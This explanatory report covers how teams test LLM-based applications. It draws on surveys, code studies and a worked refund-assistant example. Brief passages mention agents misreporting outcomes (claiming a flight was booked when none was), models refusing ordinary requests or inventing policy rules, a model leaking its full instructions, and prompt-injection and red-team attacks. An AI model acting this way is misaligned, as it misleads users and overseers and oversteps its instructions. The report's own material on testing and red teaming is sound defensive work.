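# How developers test applications built on large language models before release

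## What has to be tested in an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM application is a product that combines an LLM with instructions, data sources, tools and an interface. Examples include a shop's support chat, a program that turns a doctor's conversation into clinical notes, and an assistant that edits code. The lab is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the organisation that builds or runs the application. It usually rents the model and sends each request to servers run by the lab or a hosting company.

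Most deployers do not modify the model. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied twenty teams that run agents, which are applications where the model works through several steps and can use tools. Seventeen of the twenty used closed models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) the lab does not release. Fourteen did no further training and shaped their product with written instructions and ordinary code. A deployer deciding whether to release therefore has to judge a product that it only partly built.

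### One request, from complaint to refund

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) sketches a test for a very similar case, with a policy lookup, an identity check, a refund tool and a confirmation message.

The customer's message first reaches the harness, the code around the model that manages its context, tools, memory and settings. The harness adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application sends to the model with every request, such as to be polite, discuss only orders, and check identity before any refund. The deployer writes these instructions and can change them quickly. The lab influences this step indirectly, because its training determines how reliably the model follows the instructions. A system prompt can fail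 because it leaves out a case, such as when the kettle was a gift and someone else's name is on the order, or because two of its rules conflict.

Next the harness searches the shop's documents and adds the passage on refunds, because the model probably wasn't trained on the shop's current rules. The deployer owns the documents and, in most cases, the search. If the search returns last year's policy, the model can follow it exactly and still give the customer a wrong answer.

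The application then sends the assembled text to the model. The deployer chooses the model and a few settings, while the lab controls the weights, the safety training and usually the servers. Some settings may be unavailable. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature, the setting for how randomly the model chooses each token. The lab's monitoring can also stop a conversation for review while an agent is working. The most common failures at this step are that the model invents a refund rule that isn't in the policy or refuses an ordinary request.

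To issue a refund, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its inputs, and the deployer's code carries it out. The test in Anthropic's sketch expects an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation. The deployer decides which tools exist and what limits the code enforces. Code can enforce a refund cap whatever the model outputs, whereas the model may exceed a cap stated only in the system prompt. Neither kind of cap prevents a refund for the wrong order.

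The last thing to test is the reply. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript (the full record of the exchange) from the outcome (the state of the shop's or airline's systems afterwards). For example, a flight-booking agent can end with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. The refund test therefore looks up the ticket and the refund in the shop's records and checks that the exchange took no more than ten turns. It also uses a second language model to rate whether the reply showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy text.

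Faults can travel along this chain. In an example from *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a formatting error in the outer software leads to an incorrect prompt, which then causes an abnormal answer. Someone who reads only the answer will probably attribute the fault to the model rather than the outer software.

### Why ordinary software tests fit badly

A conventional software test feeds the program a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. Such tests still work for the conventional code that makes up much of an LLM application. Ma and colleagues divide an application into a shell (interfaces, data formats, retries after an error), a layer that assembles prompts, and the model. Behaviour becomes less predictable and testing costs more as you move from the shell to the model, where exact comparison mostly stops working.

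One reason is that the same input can give different outputs. To produce a token, the model computes a score *z* for every candidate, and the server draws one at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. With two candidates that score 2 and 1, the better one comes up 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches zero the top candidate wins every time, so a temperature of zero ought to give identical answers.

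Setting a model's temperature to zero often does not make it give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

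The cause is rounding in the server's arithmetic. A server handles several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap them, so the answer depends partly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic and got 1,000 identical answers, but the change slowed the model. In a separate trial, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. A deployer that rents its model cannot make this change because it does not run the servers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still lists regression suites (tests that look for things a change has broken) among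 the tools that wrongly rely on repeatable output.

Passing a test once is weak evidence that an LLM application is reliable. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. This matters for a support assistant, which has to succeed with every customer.

Even if a model's output were perfectly repeatable, testing would still be difficult because many answers are acceptable. The assistant can grant a refund in any number of wordings, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds that acceptability may depend on who is asking, such as a product manager or a technical lead. A test that is too strict therefore fails good answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 where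 it expected 96.124991…. After researchers fixed the faults and made the test harness less restrictive, the score rose to 95%. People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In a simulated flight booking, the same model failed the test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers this a better solution for the user, but an airline might well consider it a failure.

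Tests also have to cover the variety of user input. Customers misspell words, change the subject, paste in whole emails and ask for two things at once, and the model's answer can shift with the phrasing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a column in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, describes failures as sparse and subtle, and states that real confidence often requires millions of inputs. No team writes that many by hand. Ma and colleagues suggest testing groups of rephrasings instead. For example, a test could give a code-writing model 100 descriptions of the same function and require working code for at least 95.

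Finally, the model can change after testing. With an ordinary software library, the deployer decides when to install a new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that deployers lose this control with rented models, since the provider can change the weights, safety policies or servers behind an unchanged address. Some addresses are meant to switch between models. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI switched it to a newer model on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026, and recommends other models for production use. Models with fixed names are more stable, but they can still change. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, processed images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

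Unannounced changes are harder to count. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) and compared the probabilities of the first token returned. Over more than four months, across ten providers, they found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and none occurred at OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. This suggests that the risk lies mainly with companies that host other people's models. However, the evidence is indirect. Of the four providers whose responses the researchers report, two did not reply and two would not share details. The method also cannot check GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI does not supply the token probabilities it needs.

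Developers have to switch models when a provider retires the one they use. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, although the listed notice for GPT-4o came only three months ahead. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice on its *Model deprecations* page, and requests to a model fail once it is retired. Both labs advise customers to try the replacement on their own tasks before switching. This is sensible because Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break a working agent, and that teams may have to keep the old model running alongside the new one.

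### Testing a model and testing an application

*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluating a model from evaluating a product. A model test measures general capability. The lab or an outside group runs the model on a benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and publishes the score. An application test checks whether the model does the job for a particular group of users when combined with a specific system prompt, documents, tools and interface. A model with the top benchmark score can still fail as a refund assistant, for example by issuing refunds under last year's policy. A well-placed limit in the application's code can also make a mediocre model good enough.

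A bad score on a test of the whole product does not show which part to repair. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that the cause may be "the combination of these six things" rather than the model call. If the model is at fault, a deployer that rents it can usually only change the instructions, the retrieval or the settings, or switch to another model.

A lab is also the deployer when it ships a product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It controls the weights, the harness and the system prompt, so it has to test both the model and the application. It still goes through an early, informal stage of testing, even though it built the model. Anthropic first developed Claude Code using feedback from employees and outside users, and later added automated tests, starting with narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits.

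### The methods, roughly in the order a team meets them

Testing usually starts with a vibe check, in which someone, normally the developer or designer building the application, tries it and judges it by impression. They often do this within minutes of a change.

Impressions of an application's output are hard to compare from one week to the next, so the team writes a test set, which is a fixed list of inputs, often with expected answers. The team reruns it after each change. Engineers usually maintain the list, and people who know the subject supply or check the answers. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. A collection of test sets with automatic scoring is called an eval suite. Teams use it mainly to catch regressions, which are changes that worsen something that used to work.

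Some qualities have to be judged by reading the outputs. In a spot check, a person reviews a small sample, preferably someone with relevant expertise, such as a lawyer for a legal research product. Because reading is slow, teams pass part of the work to an LLM judge, a language model that grades the application's outputs. Engineers set up the judge, and experts compare its grades with their own. To test longer conversations, teams can also use a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer.

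Red teaming means deliberately trying to make the application misbehave, for instance by persuading the assistant to refund an order that never existed. Subject experts, security staff or hired outsiders do this work. Like the earlier methods, it is normally part of offline evaluation, which means any testing done before a version reaches real users.

In dogfooding, a company's staff use the product for their work. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they release internally first because mistakes do less damage there and someone is around to notice them. An A/B test gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. Product managers and data analysts usually run it, and it needs days or weeks and a lot of traffic to give a clear result.

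Monitoring begins at release and continues for as long as the product runs. The operations or product team watches error rates, complaints and thumbs-down ratings, and reads samples of real conversations. The team can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after a customer has run into them.

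## What developers say they do, and what their code shows

Researchers can find out how teams test LLM applications by asking them or by reading the tests in their code. It helps to do both, because people who answer a survey may describe the process they wish they had, and a code repository doesn't record informal testing, such as an afternoon spent chatting with a prototype.

Three surveys supply most of the self-reported figures. Pan and colleagues interviewed twenty teams and ran an online survey from July to October 2025. It drew 306 valid responses, and their main results come from the 86 that described an agent in production or in a pilot. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies with ties to one startup accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked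 on Microsoft's LLM products, then emailed a survey to 12,878 Microsoft staff who had added code to a repository containing LLM code. Fewer than 3% replied, and 182 of the 332 responses included answers to the questions about LLMs.

### People do most of the checking

Among the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues, the most common method was human checking (74%), followed by LLM judges (52%) and rule-based checks (42%), such as grammar checks or rules written by a subject expert. Respondents could choose several methods.

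Only 31 people answered this question, so the percentages stand for 23, 16 and 13 respondents. The question was in an optional second part of the questionnaire, and many people had stopped by then. Even if the 31 were a random sample of all deployed agents, the true share behind the 74% figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The equivalent ranges for judges (35% to 68%) and rules (26% to 59%) overlap so much that the survey is only weak evidence that judges are more common than rules.

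A bigger problem is that the survey question didn't separate tests before release from checks on live outputs. Respondents picked methods "currently integrated into your system" that gave them confidence in its outputs. One interviewed team runs an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems and recommends a repair, which an engineer then carries out. The engineer's approval counts as human checking, even if nobody tested the agent beforehand. The 74% is therefore the share of teams that rely on human checking at any stage, and the share that have people grade outputs before each release is probably lower.

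The figure for judges has a similar weakness. Pan and colleagues use "model-based evaluation" and "LLM-as-a-judge" for the same 52%, but the questionnaire offered "LLM-as-a-Judge" as one of six model-based methods. Another was to generate several answers to the same question and compare them. The share that uses a judge may therefore be lower. Every interviewed team that used a judge also had people review outputs. In two cases, the judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts received the low-scoring ones plus a random sample of the rest.

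At Microsoft, 76.6% of survey respondents reported spending manual effort on evaluation. Interviews by Nahar and colleagues help explain why. Teams had trouble agreeing on what counted as a failure, and one interviewee named "What is a bug?" as the hardest question. A team that generated concluding slides for presentations could count bullet points and measure sentence length automatically, but it also had to judge how good the slide was and whether its content matched the source. Several teams brought in linguists or researchers to work out which qualities to measure.

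The survey figures of 76.6% in 2024 and 74% in 2025 support the conclusion that human judgement remained common after automatic graders had become widely available. They don't show that nothing changed between those years, because the two surveys had different respondents and questions, and the closeness of the numbers is probably a coincidence.

Beginners also test by hand. *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) examines 99 student project reports. Some students tried different prompts and read the results, while others wrote test cases in advance. One linked the test cases to a list of requirements. Another wrote scripted cases but still had to read every output to check whether it followed the prompt. A third described a looser method: "we had altered our query many times until we received consistent and correct results".

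That last approach is a reasonable way to write a prompt but a poor way to test one. The student stops at the first wording that works on the examples at hand, so success on those examples is guaranteed and gives little information about how the prompt will handle the next user's question. To learn that, the student would need to test the prompt on questions they didn't use to choose the wording.

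### Why many teams have no test set

Fifteen of the twenty teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no test set with expected answers. These teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live product. The other five had built their own sets. One started from scratch and had experts write the correct answers, while four assembled theirs from existing material, such as old test cases, logs and support tickets.

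The teams gave practical reasons for not using ready-made test sets. Regulated fields have little public data, so a team that automates insurance approvals and another that diagnoses system faults each spent months collecting and labelling examples. A company that automates communication for business clients could not reuse one client's test set for the next, because every client had its own tools and local style of dialogue. It relied instead on A/B tests and client feedback.

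Feedback can also arrive too late to be useful. The insurance team may learn that an answer was wrong only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Coding agents are an exception because a developer can compile the code and run its tests within minutes.

These reasons explain the lack of large, reliable test sets better than they explain the lack of small ones. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. A team with a separate set-up for each client could keep 20 past conversations per client. Late feedback makes it hard to know the right answer to a new case, but teams can use old cases whose outcomes are already known. Someone still has to choose the cases, check the expected answers and update them when the rules change, and in insurance or medicine that person's time is expensive.

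The startups surveyed by Lu and colleagues show more variety. Each company placed itself on a five-step scale:

- Seven of the 27 (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for judging their product.
- Nine (33.3%) had a small set of "golden samples", which staff inspected by hand.
- Three (11.1%) had structured test sets with automatic scoring.
- Six (22.2%) were at the top of the scale, with A/B tests whose results fed back into development.

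The two remaining companies presumably chose the fifth step, for which the paper gives no figure.

The 11.1% probably understates the share of companies with automatic tests, because each company could choose only one step and some of the six at the top probably had automatic scoring as well. If all six did, the share would be a third. At least twelve of the companies had a test set, counting those with a small golden set that someone rereads by hand. Since 19 of the 27 were already in early commercial use or operating at scale, a good number were selling to customers with little to compare a new version against.

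### Who tests, and how confident they are afterwards

At 19 of the 27 startups (70.4%), the developers who wrote the code also tested it as a side task. Five startups had dedicated testers, and three relied entirely on user feedback after release.

Lu and colleagues also asked companies how confident they were, after each change to the model or the prompt, that the new version was better. Seven reported high confidence, 17 (63%) reported low confidence and two reported none. The question didn't apply to the remaining company, which did not yet make frequent updates.

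The survey cannot establish that companies lack confidence because they lack tests. In the published results, "high confidence" comes with the explanation that the company has an established evaluation system, and "low confidence" with the explanation that it lacks a reliable one. If respondents saw the answers in that form, a company with good tests and persistent doubts had no answer that fit. The published results also don't compare the confidence of companies at different steps of the evaluation scale, which would have been a fairer test of the idea.

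In the same survey, sixteen companies named unstable or inconsistent output as a core problem, and fourteen named failures to follow instructions in complicated situations. These complaints suggest why occasional testing would leave doubts. A developer who tries a new prompt three times will probably miss a fault that appears once in thirty attempts, and developers who test as a side task have little time for more attempts.

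There is also reason to be cautious about the survey. The researchers cite it as a motivation for the benchmark they were building and for their method of turning company requirements into automatic tests. Twenty-three of the fifty invited companies did not take part, and companies that struggled with evaluation may have been keener to reply.

### What a large company adds

Microsoft was using many more methods, even in 2024. The table shows the share of respondents to Nahar and colleagues' survey who had tried each practice, including those who did not find it useful.

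| Practice | Share who had tried it |
|---|---|
| Tests beyond unit tests, such as reliability and availability | 61% |
| Quality measures worked out with experts | 57% |
| LLM judges for subjective qualities | 50.6% |
| Team standards for evaluation | 48.7% |
| Red teaming for harmful output | 48% |
| Checks that accept a range of outputs | 43.3% |
| Automatic tests of the whole product | 38.2% |
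| A/B tests | 36.7% |
| Written rubrics for scoring | 33.8% |
| Offline evaluation on a regular schedule | 29.6% |

Fewer than a third of respondents had tried scheduled offline evaluation, the practice most likely to reveal a change that nobody on the team made. One interviewee wanted daily runs to track the general measures. Another had seen other teams run theirs about every hour and asked how to do the same. Far more respondents had tried judges than rubrics, the written criteria a judge applies. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of those who had tried a judge had not tried a rubric.

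Microsoft also has formal release steps that a startup would struggle to copy. All the interviewed teams used canary releases, in which a new version goes to a small group first and reaches more people only if it works well. Microsoft calls the successive groups rings, and the early ones consist of its own staff. Some customers under confidentiality agreements get access before the general public. One team learned from its first ring that its feature was "pretty buggy". A Deployment Safety Board must approve every LLM feature before release and again after a significant change, such as a new model. One engineer said that after a model change, the team reruns the offline evaluation, does the red teaming, gets the board's approval, and then runs an A/B test.

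Ten of the 26 interviewees, who between them worked on seven products, recalled bugs that still reached production, and one of the ten said the model had sometimes output its entire instructions. About half of the survey respondents (49.7%) saw a large gap between offline measures and those from live use. Live measures were also limited because few users click thumbs up or thumbs down. Privacy rules prevented many developers from reading customers' conversations, so they could see that a score was falling but not why. A quarter of respondents had tried having an LLM judge read the conversations instead and return only a rating.

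Almost everyone who had tried a practice called it at least somewhat useful, and nobody who had tried A/B tests said otherwise. This is evidence that developers like these methods, but Nahar and colleagues did not measure how many faults each one found. They also note that some developers' trust was misplaced. Some teams used LLM judges even to check whether generated code was valid, which an ordinary program can decide with certainty. One interviewee counted three layers of protection, but only the filter on inputs and outputs enforced anything; the other two were the model's own training and a request in the system prompt.

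Developers' backgrounds also affected how they judged test results. A data scientist complained that engineers treated an evaluation like a set of ordinary software tests, where every test has to pass. The data scientist considered 63 failures on a benchmark acceptable because they showed the system's limits. Each attitude suits some kinds of failure. A team can tolerate some awkward summaries, but even one refund to the wrong account is a fault to fix, and a single overall score can hide that difference.

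### Limits on the agent as a substitute for tests

The many teams without a test set get their agents into production mostly by limiting what the agents do. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents carry out at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 47% carry out fewer than five. Sixteen of the twenty interviewed teams laid out the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the model plan freely.

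Teams also restrict what their agents can access or change. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, so the agents can propose changes but not make them. Three ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment. One of those agents moves old code to a newer version, and its changes enter the real codebase only after automatic checks. Another team wrote a layer of code between its agent and the production tools that hides most of the tools' functions from the agent.

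Open-source projects show the same preference. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 agent projects on GitHub in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. In 148 of them, the model can trigger commands on the user's machine, and 137 of those have some form of approval or authorisation control.

These limits reduce the damage from failures that testing missed, but they don't improve the answers. A read-only agent can still recommend the wrong repair, and the engineer has to notice the mistake. After a hundred good recommendations, the engineer may read the next one less carefully. The limits also need their own tests. Dai and colleagues found that 152 of the 157 projects offered several routes to similar powers, such as a command line and a plugin, so an approval step on one route may be missing from another.

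### What the test code covers

Code repositories give a more exact picture of automated testing than surveys can. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 39 frameworks, or toolkits for building agents, and 439 applications built with them. They studied unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program. They extracted 15,964 test functions from the frameworks alone and sorted a sample of 377 by hand according to what each one checked. To make the sample representative, they drew from each framework in proportion to its number of tests.

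More than 70% of the testing effort went to predictable code such as tools and workflows. Tools and similar resources accounted for 40.1% of the tests in applications and 29.7% in frameworks. Less than 5% of the effort went to the part where the model decides what to do, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests.

If tests for the shop assistant in the broken kettle example followed this distribution, many would check that the refund tool rejects a negative amount or that the order database returns the right record. Hardly any would check whether the assistant still asks for identification after a developer rewrites the system prompt.

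Part of the explanation is convenience. Developers often replace an outside service in a test with a mock, which returns a reply they wrote in advance. A test that mocks the model is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but it can't detect a change in the model because the model never runs. When developers do deal with variable output, they tend to loosen familiar checks, such as by looking for an expected item in the answer instead of comparing the whole text. Methods designed for unpredictable output, such as the evaluation toolkit DeepEval, appeared in only about 1% of tests.

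Hasan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary smart-home agent. A user says that it is too dark to read, and the agent turns on the lights. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes asks instead whether the user would like the reading lamp on. Both responses are sensible, and every unit test still passes. To detect the change, the developer would have to send the user's sentence to the real model many times and count how often it calls the tool that turns on the lights.

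In one respect, the sample makes the field look better tested than it is. Before the last filter, the researchers had 1,144 applications with at least two contributors and regular activity. They kept the 439 that had more than one test file and dropped the other 705, though some of those may store their tests under file names that the search didn't recognise. Still, the finding that 1% of tests involve prompts covers only the minority of projects with recognisable tests, and it isn't evidence that the rest test their prompts.

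Dai and colleagues collected their projects in May 2026 and counted projects instead of individual tests. Of the 157, 137 (87.3%) had conventional tests and 78 (49.7%) had some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial testing. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, has evaluations that check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools. The share with evaluations is much higher than in the earlier study, but the two results are compatible because a project with 800 ordinary tests and a single evaluation script counts as having evaluation, even though the script is a tiny share of its tests. The researchers recorded whether such material existed but did not check how often anyone ran it.

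Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that the model will follow them. The researchers identified 45 projects in which untrusted text might influence a sensitive action, and at least 37 of them had no tests for these attacks. The study did not confirm that an attack would succeed in any of the 45.

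### Ordinary code has gaps too

All this effort on ordinary code does not seem to have made it reliable. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined ten widely used open-source agents and measured how much of their code the existing tests run, especially in the parts of the harness that depend on the model's output. In the shop assistant, this is the code that receives a tool call, looks up the tool that the model named and unpacks the refund amount. It has to handle calls that name a tool that doesn't exist or give the amount in the wrong format.

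On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code. The share ranged from 5% in RD-Agent, an agent for data-driven research, to 93% in the coding agent Kimi Code. A test can run a line without checking the result, so the researchers also planted small artificial faults in the code to see whether any test would fail. The tests caught 34% of these faults.

Testing was thin nearly everywhere in these agents, not only in the code that handles model output, which Xiong and colleagues present as especially neglected. On average, the tests ran 49% of the lines in a whole project, only slightly more than in the code that handles model output. That code had better coverage of branches, the alternative paths that a program can take at each decision, at 41% compared with 37% for the whole project.

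These gaps let bugs through. The researchers built a program that writes tests for this part of the harness, and it found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. The developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. Teams can catch many faults of this kind with ordinary tests that use prepared model outputs, even if they have no idea how to grade a conversation.

Together, the surveys and the code suggest that automatic tests check the software around the model, with gaps, while people check the model's output. Developers can easily rerun automatic tests whenever they edit the code, but a person's reading of fifty answers applies only to the version that produced them. If nobody reads new answers after the next prompt edit, the team is relying on an old result.

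### How far the figures reach

The surveys and the code studies mostly describe different populations, so neither can be used to check the other directly. Seventeen of the twenty teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their agents without an outside framework. Hasan and colleagues found applications by their use of a framework, so every application they studied had one. A company may also keep its eval suite in a private repository, a spreadsheet or a hosted service. The finding that roughly 1% of open-source tests use specialised evaluation tools therefore doesn't contradict what survey respondents reported about using LLM judges.

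Each survey's sample is also skewed. Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks and events about agents. The teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas, and fifteen of the twenty came from mature or late-stage organisations. They describe their results as qualitative evidence and warn against treating them as estimates of how common each method is. The accelerator survey covers young companies, and the Microsoft study covers one very large company when some of its teams were still moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A hospital or city government that buys a finished assistant from a supplier could test it in ways that none of these samples cover.

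Despite these differences, heavy reliance on human judgement appears among Microsoft staff, teams with agents in production and student projects. It is hard to think of one recruitment bias that would produce this in all three. The exact percentages are much less reliable. A claim that 75% of the industry has no test set would be based on only twenty teams, fifteen of which had none.

None of the surveys followed products after release to compare failures among teams that tested differently. The five interviewed teams with their own test sets may have had fewer incidents than the other fifteen. They may also have built the sets because their products were riskier, in which case a simple comparison would make the test sets look less effective than they were.

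The questionnaires also gave respondents little way to report the most informal kind of testing. The list of methods offered by Pan and colleagues includes expert review, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming, but not a developer trying the product for ten minutes and deciding that it seems fine. On the scale used by Lu and colleagues, a company that tries its product carefully every day and one that never looks at its outputs could both be placed under "no explicit criteria". Telling these companies apart requires longer interviews with the people who try the products.

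## Informal chatting: what nineteen practitioners described

Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed nineteen people who build products on existing models, including designers, engineers, data scientists and two marketing professionals. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The participants' products included a speech system for healthcare, voice assistants for cars and a legal search tool.

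Of the 19 practitioners, 17 described collecting user feedback, 15 worked with subject experts, 13 had tried some form of automated evaluation, and 12 described vibe checks. The count for automated evaluation is generous because it includes people who only looked up public leaderboards when choosing a model. Only three were actively using an LLM judge. The count for vibe checks is probably too low, since it is hard to imagine the other seven building a product without ever trying it out.

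### What people do in a vibe check

Most of the twelve struggled to explain what they did. They talked about a gut feeling or entirely subjective judgements. Only three could describe their procedure clearly.

The most detailed account came from a designer working on a creative-writing assistant. She ran the same kind of prompt for several fictional characters, then judged whether each result, said aloud, would sound like a real person and whether it sounded like that character. She entered a mark out of ten in a huge spreadsheet and, at the end, checked which prompt was doing best. She still said the outcome was based on vibes, and every mark did depend on her own ear. But she could compare prompts on similar material and look up her earlier marks rather than rely on memory.

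When a researcher at an educational platform liked or disliked an output, he tried to work out why and added the reason to a list of quality markers. He then gave the list to an LLM as grading criteria. He found numerical grades less useful than specific examples of where an output was strong or weak, and he made the final decision himself.

Others used informal testing to prepare for later work. One data scientist showed colleagues an imperfect prototype so that they would see its errors and start thinking about safeguards. Another, who works on tools for law enforcement, chats with a model to find out what to look for in its answers. He then generates a larger batch of answers with different models, system prompts and temperatures, and exports it to a spreadsheet for users to rate.

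*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) reports similar habits from interviews with five practitioners who build products such as banking chatbots and tools that summarise call-centre conversations. On one team, three developers spent one or two hours at a time typing in queries and checking the logs. If the results looked good after roughly 100 queries, they locked the system prompt. On another team, company representatives could review outputs only about once a month, so the developers judged the versions in between by feel. A developer can rewrite a prompt in a few seconds, and a monthly review doesn't help them decide whether to keep the new wording.

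### A score of 0.5 and no plan

Teams that do measure quality can still struggle to agree on what to measure. A researcher at a company that makes case-management software told van der Maden and colleagues that she had called a meeting to decide what to evaluate, but the designers, product managers and engineers turned out to be talking about different things. They eventually chose groundedness, which measures how well the customer's documents support an answer, because it was the option they objected to least.

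She then asked what the team would do about a groundedness score of 0.5. The developers didn't want to answer. The AI engineer kept pushing for a plan, but the team offered only to monitor for trends. Nobody answered when she asked whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score.

Van der Maden and colleagues describe a "results-actionability gap", in which a team has evaluation results but cannot turn them into improvements. Seventeen of the nineteen practitioners described some version of it. The main technical reason is that the prompt, retrieval and model all affect the same score.

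Suppose the shop assistant from the kettle example scores 0.5 because half its answers contain a statement that the retrieved documents don't support. The search may have returned the delivery policy instead of the refund policy, so the model guessed. Or the search may have worked, but the system prompt tells the assistant to be reassuring, so it promises a refund within three days. Or the model may invent details whatever the prompt and documents contain. The team would have to repair the search in the first case, rewrite the prompt in the second and perhaps change models in the third.

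The team can narrow this down by pasting the correct passage into each request by hand and rerunning the same questions. If the score rises sharply, the problem was probably in the search. If it doesn't, the team can keep the passages fixed and try a different prompt, then a different model. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time like this and writing down each result.

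A team that changes one thing at a time also needs enough answers to tell an improvement from luck. If it scores 50 answers before a change and 50 new ones after it, a rise in the share of good answers from 0.5 to 0.6 means only five more good answers. Even if the change did nothing, a difference at least that large in either direction would appear about a third of the time.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for adjusting LLM-based scoring, explains the gap differently: people can't act on a score because they can't see how the grader arrived at it. This fits the researcher at the educational platform, who wanted examples instead of numbers. However, even with a clear explanation of the 0.5, the shop would not know whether the unsupported promise came from the prompt or the model.

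A team can hold back a release without knowing why its groundedness score is low, if it has agreed beforehand which scores are unacceptable. The team in the groundedness example had no such agreement, and better diagnostic tools would not have given it one. The count of seventeen combines people who couldn't trace a fault with people who had no plan for using their results, so it doesn't show how common either problem is.

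Like scores, impressions don't show developers what to change. One team gave its training-support chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronizing. The team accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone, the persona or the length of the replies.

### How many chats it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose that a fault appears in a share *p* of conversations. A single chat avoids it with probability 1 − *p*. If the chats are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances in the next, these probabilities multiply:

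$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ chats}) = (1-p)^n$$

With a failure rate of 2%, twenty chats miss the fault 67% of the time, since 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67. To find how many chats give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, set the formula equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a 2% fault the answer is 149 chats, after rounding up.

| Failure rate | Chance that 20 chats miss it | Chance that 100 chats miss it | Chats needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
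|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | almost zero | 9 |
| 10% | 12% | almost zero | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

Chatting is a good way to find common faults. If an assistant is too wordy in 30% of its replies, someone will notice within a few minutes. But the three developers who locked their prompt after about 100 queries had, at best, a 63% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 1% of the time. In a product that handles 10,000 conversations a day, users would meet that fault about 100 times.

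By the same arithmetic, a team that sees no failures in 100 chats can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the calculation to software that reads financial documents. A team needs about 2,995 error-free readings to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one critical field in 1,000 is wrong.

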